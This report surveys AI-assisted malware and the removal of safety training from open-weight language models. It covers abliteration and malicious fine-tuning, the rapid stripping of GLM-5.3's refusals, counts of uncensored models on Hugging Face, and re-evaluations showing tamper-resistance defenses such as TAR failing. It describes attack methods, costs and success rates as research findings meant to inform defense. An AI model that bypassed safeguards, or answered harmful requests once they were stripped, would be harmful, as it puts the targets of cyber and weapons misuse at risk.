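In June 2025, Google found malware designed to rewrite itself using a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the program, PROMPTFLUX, as experimental. It requests new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model, and one variant was meant to do so every hour. The samples Google examined had some unfinished features and could not yet compromise a device. Google was able to disable the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX because the malware depended on a model running on Google's own servers. The same report describes a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine. It used a language model to write some of its commands while it ran, and it was the first such malware the Threat Intelligence Group had seen in a live operation.

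Zlob could produce a new file on request in 2010, so an hourly rewrite is slow by comparison. More importantly, a language model can change the code itself, rather than just the wrapping as a packer does, which leaves less for a signature to match. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports a case from June 2026 in which an intruder used an AI-written script to map a company's network. Nobody had seen the script before, so signatures were no help. The intrusion otherwise followed a familiar pattern, starting with a login using stolen credentials.

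How common such malware appears depends on the source. Arctic Wolf searched malware collections for traces of AI, such as tutorial-style comments in the code, and found 22,331 files from February 2025 to February 2026. Signature-based antivirus products had missed 39 percent of them when the company collected them. Roughly 8 percent contained code to call an AI model while running, mostly for simple jobs such as choosing names or writing messages. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (August 2026) reported the security company Kaspersky's assessment that language models were generating substantial portions of malicious software.

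Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is more skeptical. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started with 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, including some that only used the name of an AI product as bait. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers running the company's main security product, which raised an alert for all 12. Most of the rest were demonstrations, researchers' tests or conventional malware with AI branding. The two companies' findings are compatible, since one counted files in collections and the other looked for files on customers' machines. Both companies say that AI has changed how people write malware more than what the malware does, and that security products can still catch it by watching its behavior.

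Both companies sell products that watch behavior, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The Unit 42 sample also contains only malware that somebody had already found, and its data from customers' machines end in June 2025. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift by attackers from simple prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. The evidence supports the claim that behavioral detection coped with the AI-assisted malware of 2025, but it is too old to settle whether such detection copes now.

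### Why a beatable detector is still worth having

An antivirus product would eventually fail without updates, but in practice vendors keep updating their products. VirusTotal updates its engines daily, according to Zhu and colleagues, and an update protects every customer who installs it, including those the malware hasn't reached yet. Scanning services often pass submitted files on to antivirus vendors, so a suspicious file submitted by one person can lead to a signature in many products.

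Vendors also keep part of the detector on their own servers. Unit 42 describes a fake recipe application that appeared at more than 50 organizations. It carried a valid-looking digital signature, so the check of the file itself did not stop it at first. Software on the customers' machines then flagged the unusual signer and what appeared to be packed or encrypted material in the file. The company's cloud service ran the file in a sandbox and returned the verdict that blocked it. According to Unit 42, the program never ran successfully on a protected machine. Malware authors can buy an antivirus product and practice against the part that runs on a desktop, but they can't take the cloud service apart, and any file they send to it gives the vendor a sample to study.

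Meanwhile, attackers have to keep spending, though the amounts are small. Caballero and colleagues found that a thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the countries most in demand, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 or $8 in those least in demand. Customers of these services also pay for packers, and they need new installations whenever antivirus software cleans up the old ones. The researchers considered 10 to 18 cents per computer cheap enough for criminals to rebuild a whole network of hijacked machines after the authorities had taken it down.

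Malware authors probably have the advantage on the cost test from the first section, at least against signatures, because repackaging a file is nearly automatic, while recognizing the new one may take an analyst's time. Antivirus survives because it does better on the other two tests. The vendor can respond after seeing the attack (the last-move test), and an update restores protection on machines that already have the product (the repair test). The vendor doesn't need to make each evasion difficult, as long as it can respond before most customers encounter the new file. Released weights fail both the last-move and repair tests, so the long survival of antivirus software gives a publisher of weights little reason for confidence.

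### A detector that nobody updates

A released model is most like an antivirus product that ships once and never changes. In a small experiment of this kind, the traffic signatures from August 2010 still matched 77 percent of downloads after two months without updates. This result probably overstates how well safeguards in released weights would hold up.

Those signatures lost effectiveness gradually because they covered dozens of malware families with different owners. When one owner changed a program's traffic, the signatures still worked against the other families. A model's safeguard can lose most of its effect suddenly once one attacker publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard removed, although it still stops people who never look for that copy.

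The two defenses also run in different places. Antivirus software runs on the computer of somebody who wants protection and can add a second product or disconnect the machine if the first one fails. A safeguard in weights runs on the computer of the person it is supposed to stop. Malware authors can test in private too, but their program must eventually work on a victim's machine, where the defenses may have changed since the test. Someone attacking a downloaded model has succeeded once the attack works in testing, because they test on the copy they intend to use.

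The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. An antivirus product has to judge any program that anyone might write, and Cohen's proof depends on this, whereas a model developer protects one particular file. The failure of every fixed detector therefore doesn't imply that every safeguard in a fixed set of weights must fail.

### When the malware author is the defender

The roles can also be reversed. Malware authors often obfuscate their programs, making the code hard to read so that analysts cannot easily work out what it does. The malware author is then defending a file, and the analyst is attacking it. Like a publisher of weights, the author has handed over the whole file, and the analyst can take it apart in private for as long as necessary.

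Caballero and colleagues were in the analyst's position when they built their imitation downloaders. Imitating a simple downloader, which used ordinary web requests, took an average of one day's work, including testing. The advanced ones took two to five days because they used undocumented and often encrypted protocols. Analysts could still work out an encrypted protocol, since a downloader has to carry whatever it needs to talk to its own service, so the criminals gained a few days at most.

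A delay of a few days can help a business that changes its files that often. The services could also respond to the researchers. They frequently changed the addresses that supplied the malware, and the simple imitations stopped working until the researchers found the new addresses. While the team was testing its imitation of the Zlob downloader, that service's operators banned one of its computers, though the team got around the ban by switching to another internet address. The criminals could respond in these ways because they still ran the servers and could send out new versions. Someone who has published weights has only the delay that the file itself provides, and needs that delay to be much longer than five days.

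Obfuscation eventually fails because the malicious code is still in the file. Malware that steals passwords has to contain the instructions for stealing them, however thoroughly its author has scrambled the code. Refusal training has the same weakness, since the dangerous knowledge remains in the model's weights. If a developer instead leaves dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

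## Refusal training: how quickly and widely it has been removed

Developers of the major open-weight models typically apply refusal training before release, and it can work well when people run the model as published. But researchers have been removing it cheaply since 2023, and thousands of altered models are now free to download.

### What refusal training changes

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights because it scores only the model's responses, not what the model knows. Andrew Lee and colleagues found something similar in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). After they trained GPT-2, a small model, to avoid toxic language, it kept the ability to produce such language but had learned to bypass that ability.

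In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Models became much more likely to answer when that part was removed. Researchers call refusal training shallow because it changes whether a model answers without changing the information it contains.

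The small amount of training needed to remove refusals is further evidence that refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model virology, so if it answers virology questions after training on ten examples, most of the information must already have been in its weights.

Attackers can remove refusals in two broad ways. They can train the model further, which is known as malicious fine-tuning, or they can edit the weights directly, which is often called abliteration and needs no new training run. Developers have to consider both, because a defense designed to survive fine-tuning may not survive an edit.

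### What removal cost in 2023 and 2024

In an early demonstration, described in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, after which it complied with harmful requests. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's safeguards, though less severely, so a customer might weaken them accidentally.

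Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples its customers upload and reject some of them. Meta could not do this with Llama 2 because it had published the weights. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from the Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 each. Researchers working on Llama 3 in 2024 also put the cost at no more than a few hundred dollars.

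Those figures are out of date. Models were much weaker then, so an altered copy was far less useful to a criminal than one is today. The largest open-weight models have since grown, which makes each attempt to remove refusal training more expensive, but software now automates much of the skilled work.

### From release to altered copy

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), is a well-documented recent case. Z.ai introduced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights until August 28. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to harden the model before releasing the weights.

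Copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were online within days of its release, as Vonk reports in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). By September 8, eleven days after the release, a startup was selling access to a version it had altered itself, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Removing the refusals therefore took less time than the two weeks Z.ai had spent preparing the weights for release.

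One model isn't enough to establish a typical lag. By November 11, uploaders were also offering altered versions of two other recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 and Kimi K3.1, but Stokel-Walker doesn't say how long after release they appeared. A lag of days is plausible for other popular models, since many people already know how to remove refusal training and can start as soon as the weights are public.

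Vonk reports that Anthropic researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to alter GLM-5.3 and estimated that a team with practice would need only about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 percent before, and did no worse on science questions. An uploader who published another altered version claims a refusal rate of 7.5 percent. Two weeks of safety work at an AI lab almost certainly costs more than $1,200, so the attacker is well ahead on the cost test.

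Removing the refusals mattered more for GLM-5.3 than it had for Llama 2. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release to the public, succeeded 56 times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which scores such tests differently, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.

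In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) present the Anthropic work and conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of that difference comes from access. Of the three techniques in Vonk's account, outsiders can try only one on Claude, because Anthropic's service doesn't permit the second and the third requires the weights. That third technique, direct editing, succeeded 100 percent of the time.

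Vonk also points out that Anthropic profits from the argument that closed models are safer, and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's overall judgment of Z.ai, but less of a reason to doubt that the refusals were removed, since other people also removed them.

GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, so someone who downloads an altered copy can't run it on a laptop. The startup removed that obstacle for its customers by running the model on its own machines. But a hosted service is easier to act against than a file, because the authorities can order it to close or hand over its records. Someone who rents the hardware and runs a downloaded copy doesn't depend on such a service.

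### How many altered models there are

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards, and that many of them were still there in November. This count is only a rough guide because it misses altered models without those tags and can include the same model several times in different formats.

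In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at the company 10a Labs counted original altered models separately from repackaged copies. They searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had a language model sort the results. They found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, about 2.4 copies for each original. Most repackaging compresses a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The totals are approximate because no human checked the sorting and the researchers did not measure its error rate.

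An earlier count is about as high but broader. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, including models that never had safeguards. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, accounts for more than 19 million downloads. Because the count includes such models, it doesn't measure how often people removed safeguards.

The number of new altered models has risen sharply. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of free software that automated the work, which had previously required a good understanding of how language models are built. The number of accounts publishing such models also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and 61 percent of these accounts published only one model.

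Garcia and colleagues found models with their refusal training removed from several companies and countries, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models. Western models account for 57 percent of the total and Chinese models for 38 percent. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to close to half since the spring of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to the popularity of Qwen rather than to any preference for Chinese models.

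These totals alone are a poor measure of danger. About 41 percent of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a good home computer but much less capable than GLM-5.3. Many alterations are also incomplete. Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Sokhansanj (2025), in which altered models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. People want altered models for purposes ranging from role-play to crime, and a small model that usually complies is good enough for many of those purposes.

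### What the platform does about them

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. How it applies to a model that will answer anything is less clear, since removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model a tool for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that enforcement was uneven. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions, and other uploaders were openly marketing models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others. Lin and colleagues had noted in 2025 that the site did not screen for these models before they were posted and acted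 only on reports from users.

Researchers disagree about how strict the site should be. Arditi, whose 2024 discovery helped make direct editing possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but considers distributing altered models to everyone a different matter.

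Stricter enforcement would probably do more to slow casual users than to reduce the supply. Garcia and colleagues argue that taking down an original model has little effect because copies remain in other accounts, formats and sites. Their example is an account that published 936 repackaged models and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that copies persist elsewhere but don't say how many, so the example supports their argument but doesn't measure the effect of a takedown. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence that the models spread. They found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms.

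Repackaging is much more concentrated than refusal removal. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged copies, so a site could make new altered models noticeably harder to find in convenient form by acting against a few accounts. A takedown still fails the repair test, because it doesn't reach the copies already on people's computers.

### Whether newer models resist better

Although developers have known since 2023 that refusals are easy to remove, removal has not become uniformly harder in newer models, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which compared older and newer releases in five pairs.

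The GLM-5.3 case doesn't suggest a general improvement either. Its refusals cost more to remove than those of Llama 2, but the model is also much larger, and larger models take more computing to modify. Z.ai did set out to harden it before publishing the weights, but hardening can mean several things, and a model that is better at refusing ordinary users is not necessarily harder to alter. The usual test of refusal training is to send the model harmful prompts and count how many it declines, which doesn't measure how hard the refusals are to remove.

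Refusal training was not built to withstand someone who can change the weights, so its failure is only weak evidence about defenses designed for that purpose.

### Side effects of removal

Removing refusals could still make a model less useful to an attacker if it damaged the model's other abilities. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such damage in a task unrelated to refusal. Fafuła gave language models a set of analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and had them predict whether its share price would rise or fall the following week. He tested one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and compared each with a version that the same uploader had altered to remove refusals. The four versions each made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies over 18 weeks, or 21,600 predictions in total.

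The altered models were more optimistic than the originals, even though the originals never refused the task and removing refusals should therefore have made no difference. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered a prediction of this result before collecting the data, and the statistical uncertainty is too small to explain it.

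The altered Gemma rated its own confidence slightly lower, while the altered Qwen rated its own clearly higher. Both used fewer words expressing doubt when Fafuła asked them to criticize their own predictions. He had not registered these comparisons in the same form, and he treats the finding about doubt as exploratory.

The changes were mostly in judgment rather than ability. The two versions of Qwen followed the formatting instructions equally well. The task also required naming a concrete event that would change the prediction, which the altered Gemma did 85 percent of the time and the original 95 percent. None of the four versions could predict share prices, and the altered ones appeared to do better only in weeks when the market rose.

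Side effects like these could matter to someone who lets an altered model make decisions unsupervised, such as a criminal who uses it to choose targets, but they matter much less to someone who wants code and can test whether it runs. The study covers only two models and one uploader's work, so other alterations may do more or less damage. Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3, for example, did no worse on science questions, although that test would not have detected a change in optimism.

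Some problems come from careless packaging rather than from the removal itself. The altered Gemma that Fafuła downloaded included an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. He noticed only because he compared what the two versions received, and he had to discard the results and rerun that part of the experiment. A user who downloads an altered model may never notice such a fault, but a careful attacker can fix it, look for a better copy or start again from the published weights.

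## Training models to resist fine-tuning

Since 2023, researchers have published defenses designed to survive malicious fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Developers of these defenses often report strong resistance, but other researchers who test them usually find much less.

### Two ways to spoil an attack

Fine-tuning reduces a model's error, called the loss. An attacker needs two losses to be low after fine-tuning. Harmful loss is the model's average error in reproducing answers that fulfill harmful requests, and capability loss is its average error on ordinary tasks.

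Twelve of the fifteen defenses try to keep the model's loss on harmful text high while the attacker trains, a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. RepNoise, for example, changes the model so that harmful text produces activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) close to random noise, which should give fine-tuning little to build on. Vaccine disturbs the activations while training the model to refuse, in the hope that the refusals will also survive an attacker's changes. LoX requires no extra training. It identifies the main changes safety training made to the weights and amplifies them.

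The other three defenses let fine-tuning reduce the model's loss on harmful data but try to make its loss on ordinary tasks rise at the same time, so that a successful attack destroys the model's general ability. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent text about something else. Fine-tuning that removes this behavior should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. SEAM trains the weights so that updates that improve harmful answers tend to worsen ordinary ones.

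### How TAR simulates an attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a defense called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their main goal was a model that lacks weapons-related knowledge and doesn't regain it when an attacker retrains it on the subject. They adapted meta-learning, which researchers use to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, to find weights from which a model learns one particular subject badly.

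The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous biology, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model so that text from that field produced activations resembling random ones, while the model still handled other text normally. This alone lowered the model's score on a biosecurity test almost to the level of guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.6 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for a model with no safeguard.

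The second phase makes the safeguard harder to undo. It repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Make a copy of the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how much progress the simulated attacker has made.
3. Estimate which adjustment to the original weights would have left the attacker with less progress.
4. Calculate which adjustment would keep the model good at ordinary text.
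5. Apply a weighted sum of the two adjustments to the original weights and discard the copy.

Calculating step 3 exactly would require tracing each weight's effect through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computing. TAR instead calculates what adjustment to the copy's weights would set the attacker back, and applies that adjustment to the original weights.

TAR belongs to a group that Zloczower and colleagues call look-ahead defenses. In general form, the developer minimizes

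L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · P(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h).

Here θ is the full set of model weights, and L_def(θ) is the total loss that training minimizes. L_align(θ) is the ordinary loss for a safe and useful model, which adds the error in refusing harmful prompts to the error on harmless tasks. SimAttack is the simulated attack, D_h is the set of harmful examples it uses, and θ′ is the weights it produces. P(θ′) is a penalty that grows as those weights become more favorable to the attacker. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

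A defense's strategy depends on what it penalizes in an attacked copy of the model. An anchoring defense penalizes the copy for becoming harmful, while CTRAP, a self-destruction defense, penalizes it for still working, by training it to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

For weapons-related knowledge, TAR penalizes low entropy on the hazardous subject after the simulated attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next words, and it is highest when every word is equally likely. In a related method from 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues directly rewarded a high loss for the attacker. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. With entropy, the penalty eventually kept the attacker's loss high for the whole simulated attack.

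Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, makes the model more resistant to attacks but less capable. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 4, the average biosecurity score after attacks fell from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, but the general knowledge score also fell, from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The biosecurity scores come from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous information, rather than the dangerous information itself. Guessing scores 25 percent. When Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, its biosecurity score fell from 70.5 to 28.1 percent. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged 35.2 percent. With four other methods, it recovered to between 61 and 66 percent. TAR also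 lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields.

Results varied widely around the average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the biosecurity score at 30 percent or below, but six raised it above 50 percent, and the most successful reached 68 percent, almost the level of the undefended model. The resources an attacker needs to circumvent the defense depend on these successful attacks, not on the average.

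A second version of TAR, which protects refusals instead of restricting knowledge, was less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against this version and 72.5 percent of the time against the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4 percent of the time against this version and 14.7 percent of the time against the ordinary model.

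In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove their safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the body of the paper gave a figure of up to 5,000. In the 2025 conference version, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and reduced their example of a reasonable attacker budget from 1,000–5,000 steps to 500.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

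Between those two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the defended models each team had released and at first changed almost nothing in the original evaluations. For RepNoise, they ran the original attack five times with the original code, shuffling the training examples differently each time instead of using one fixed order as the original evaluation had. In two of the three main settings, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as one with no defense.

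The results for TAR were similar. In the original tests of three attacks, two failed completely and one raised the biosecurity score to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, all three exceeded 60 percent at least once. Because results vary between runs, an attacker may have to pay for several attempts, but this adds little protection if each attempt costs tens of dollars.

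Switching to widely used training software and slightly changing the settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Even without an attack, the first TAR model's biosecurity score rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent when the researchers asked it the same questions in a different format.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced these results to two errors. First, the data they had used to preserve the model's general abilities contained a good deal of the hazardous material the model should have lost. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, the question format no longer mattered. Second, a software library had overridden their random settings, so their test attacks presented the examples only in orders already used to train the defense. After correcting this, they ran one attack five times. It made no progress for about 500 steps in any run, but after that the results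 varied.

The corrected model was more resistant but had other problems. Qi and colleagues gave it 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with nonsense. It scored 4.8 percent on grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama model, and 21.1 percent on a programming test, compared with 54.7. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell much less, from 65.7 to 55.0 percent, probably because choosing a letter doesn't require writing coherent text. Tamirisa and colleagues had used a test of this type to measure capability, so they had underestimated how much the defense damaged the model. The corrected model also answered more harmful requests in general, with the share rising from 4.3 to 18.8 percent on one test.

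Qi and colleagues also questioned whether either defense removes knowledge. They fine-tuned both models on material that contained none of the restricted content, and much of the lost ability came back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. As with refusal training, the recovery implies that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. But when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, it improved at economics while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. Harmless training therefore doesn't always undo TAR, but the cases where it does show that the knowledge is still there.

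Despite these results, Qi and colleagues say that such defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions may work better. They mainly recommend that researchers make narrower claims, like the ratings for safes. A TL-15 label, for example, certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

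Qi and colleagues examined two defenses closely, while Hossain and colleagues, in TamperBench, compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 with a published defense. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, two of which used harmless data to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident. They tried 40 variants of each method on each model and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly it complied. For each model and method, they recorded the highest score among the variants that reduced the model's ability by no more than 10 percent.

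The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest gain among the five defended models, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18 percent of the questions on a general test correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended one, so everyone who downloaded it, not only attackers, would get a weak model.

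Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. Four made almost no difference on the two chat-trained models, where average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their general scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

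Some of these defenses had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a much shorter attack in which few of the examples were harmful. On Alibaba's Qwen3, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defense kept the score below 0.82. The first result could help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, but not a publisher of weights.

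The benchmark covers only safeguards that rely on refusal, so it doesn't test models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It also tests mostly small models. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues attacked undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights. These models reached scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

Defenses built to withstand fine-tuning have also failed against cheaper attacks that involve no training at all, according to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026).

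### What happens when the attacker keeps training

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues reported a simpler test. They applied six of the fifteen defenses separately to each of four models, then attacked with ordinary harmful fine-tuning that was not adapted to the defense. They repeated each attack at three settings for how strongly each training step changed the weights, for a total of 72 defended runs. Each run went through the same set of harmful examples three times, and the researchers measured the model's harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run.

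In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defenses made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the strongest setting, where the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The defenses usually delayed the increase only briefly, if at all. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the undefended models.

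The figure of 72 out of 72 includes runs in which harmfulness barely rose, and the smallest increase was 0.022. Some runs went well for the defender. The table compares four runs at the strongest setting, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
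| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never exceeded 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed on Llama 2, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. VAA on Zephyr was the clearest success. VAA is an anchoring defense that alters the weights slightly during safety training and concentrates on the kinds of examples the model currently handles worst. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness low at all three settings and at every measurement, but it lowered the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. VAA also failed to protect Llama 3.1.

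On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose, but general ability fell to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so this run also counts as a success for the defender. The result for CTRAP on Zephyr is less clear. The attacked model lost about 13 percent of its general ability, slightly more than Hossain and colleagues allow, but an attacker might accept that loss or stop training earlier.

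Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so their results don't show the random variation that Qi and colleagues found. The attacks also made only three passes through the data, and a longer attack might have broken VAA on Zephyr. TAR and RepNoise were not among the six defenses.

### Whether the defenses fail because they assume a finite attacker

Zloczower and colleagues think the defenses all fail because each one anticipates only some of what an attacker can do. Vaccine and VAA prepare the model for changes up to a certain size. RepNoise scrambles the activations that exist when the developer applies it. TAR and CTRAP simulate an attack of fixed length. SDD and SEAM depend on a link between harmful and ordinary behavior that further training may break. Once the weights are public, nothing keeps these conditions in place, and an attacker who keeps training can eventually move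 the weights outside the region the defense covers.

This explanation fits the results but isn't a proof, and it doesn't predict how far protection extends beyond the attacks the developer prepared for. The gap can be considerable, as with TAR, which simulated attacks of 64 steps and resisted some attacks for about 500. The argument also shows less than it may seem to, because almost every security measure, including ciphers, relies on attackers having limited resources. A finite defense could still be useful if breaking it took enough resources.

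Tamirisa and colleagues have some evidence that better simulation makes attacks harder. They trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the longer the simulation, the longer the finished model resisted. They describe this as a way to gain robustness by using more computing power. They also repaired a weakness to one type of attack, which had broken earlier versions of TAR, by adding a similar attack to the simulation. The biosecurity score after that type of attack fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent.

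Casper and colleagues suggest training defenses against a more varied set of attacks. Existing defenses each train against a narrow class, and more variety might give protection that carries over to new attacks. They also suggest running the defensive training for much longer, or making it part of pretraining instead of adding it at the end. None of the re-evaluations rules out that these changes would work, because they tested defenses that academic groups had built on small models with modest computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues, for instance, used eight graphics processors.

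But simulation is expensive for the defender. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 simulated attack steps, which bought resistance to roughly 500 real ones. An attacker who needs five attempts of 1,000 steps each would use 5,000 steps, or about a tenth of the defender's total. Steps vary in cost, so this is only a rough comparison, but it puts TAR well on the attacker's side of the cost test. To change that, resistance would have to grow faster than the cost of the simulation. The experiment with different lengths shows that resistance grows, but four lengths on one model are too few to establish how fast. (Spectral methods, which alter the weights to slow down retraining, come with a mathematical estimate of the delay.)

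Similarly, a repair can protect only models that have not yet been released. Tamirisa and colleagues could fix the vulnerability in TAR because they found it before they released the model. Six of the 26 attacks still raised the repaired version's biosecurity score above 50 percent, and a developer who learned of them after release could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art defenses withstand several hundred steps of malicious fine-tuning when people other than their creators test them. This estimate includes methods designed specifically to resist tampering. The creators often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The two figures are not directly comparable because a step usually processes several examples, but the TAR case shows that the different units don't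 fully explain the gap. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that no amount of training after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. If so, better simulation of fine-tuning attacks during training would make the knowledge harder to reach but would leave it in the weights.

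## Slowing down retraining: a defense with a proved limit

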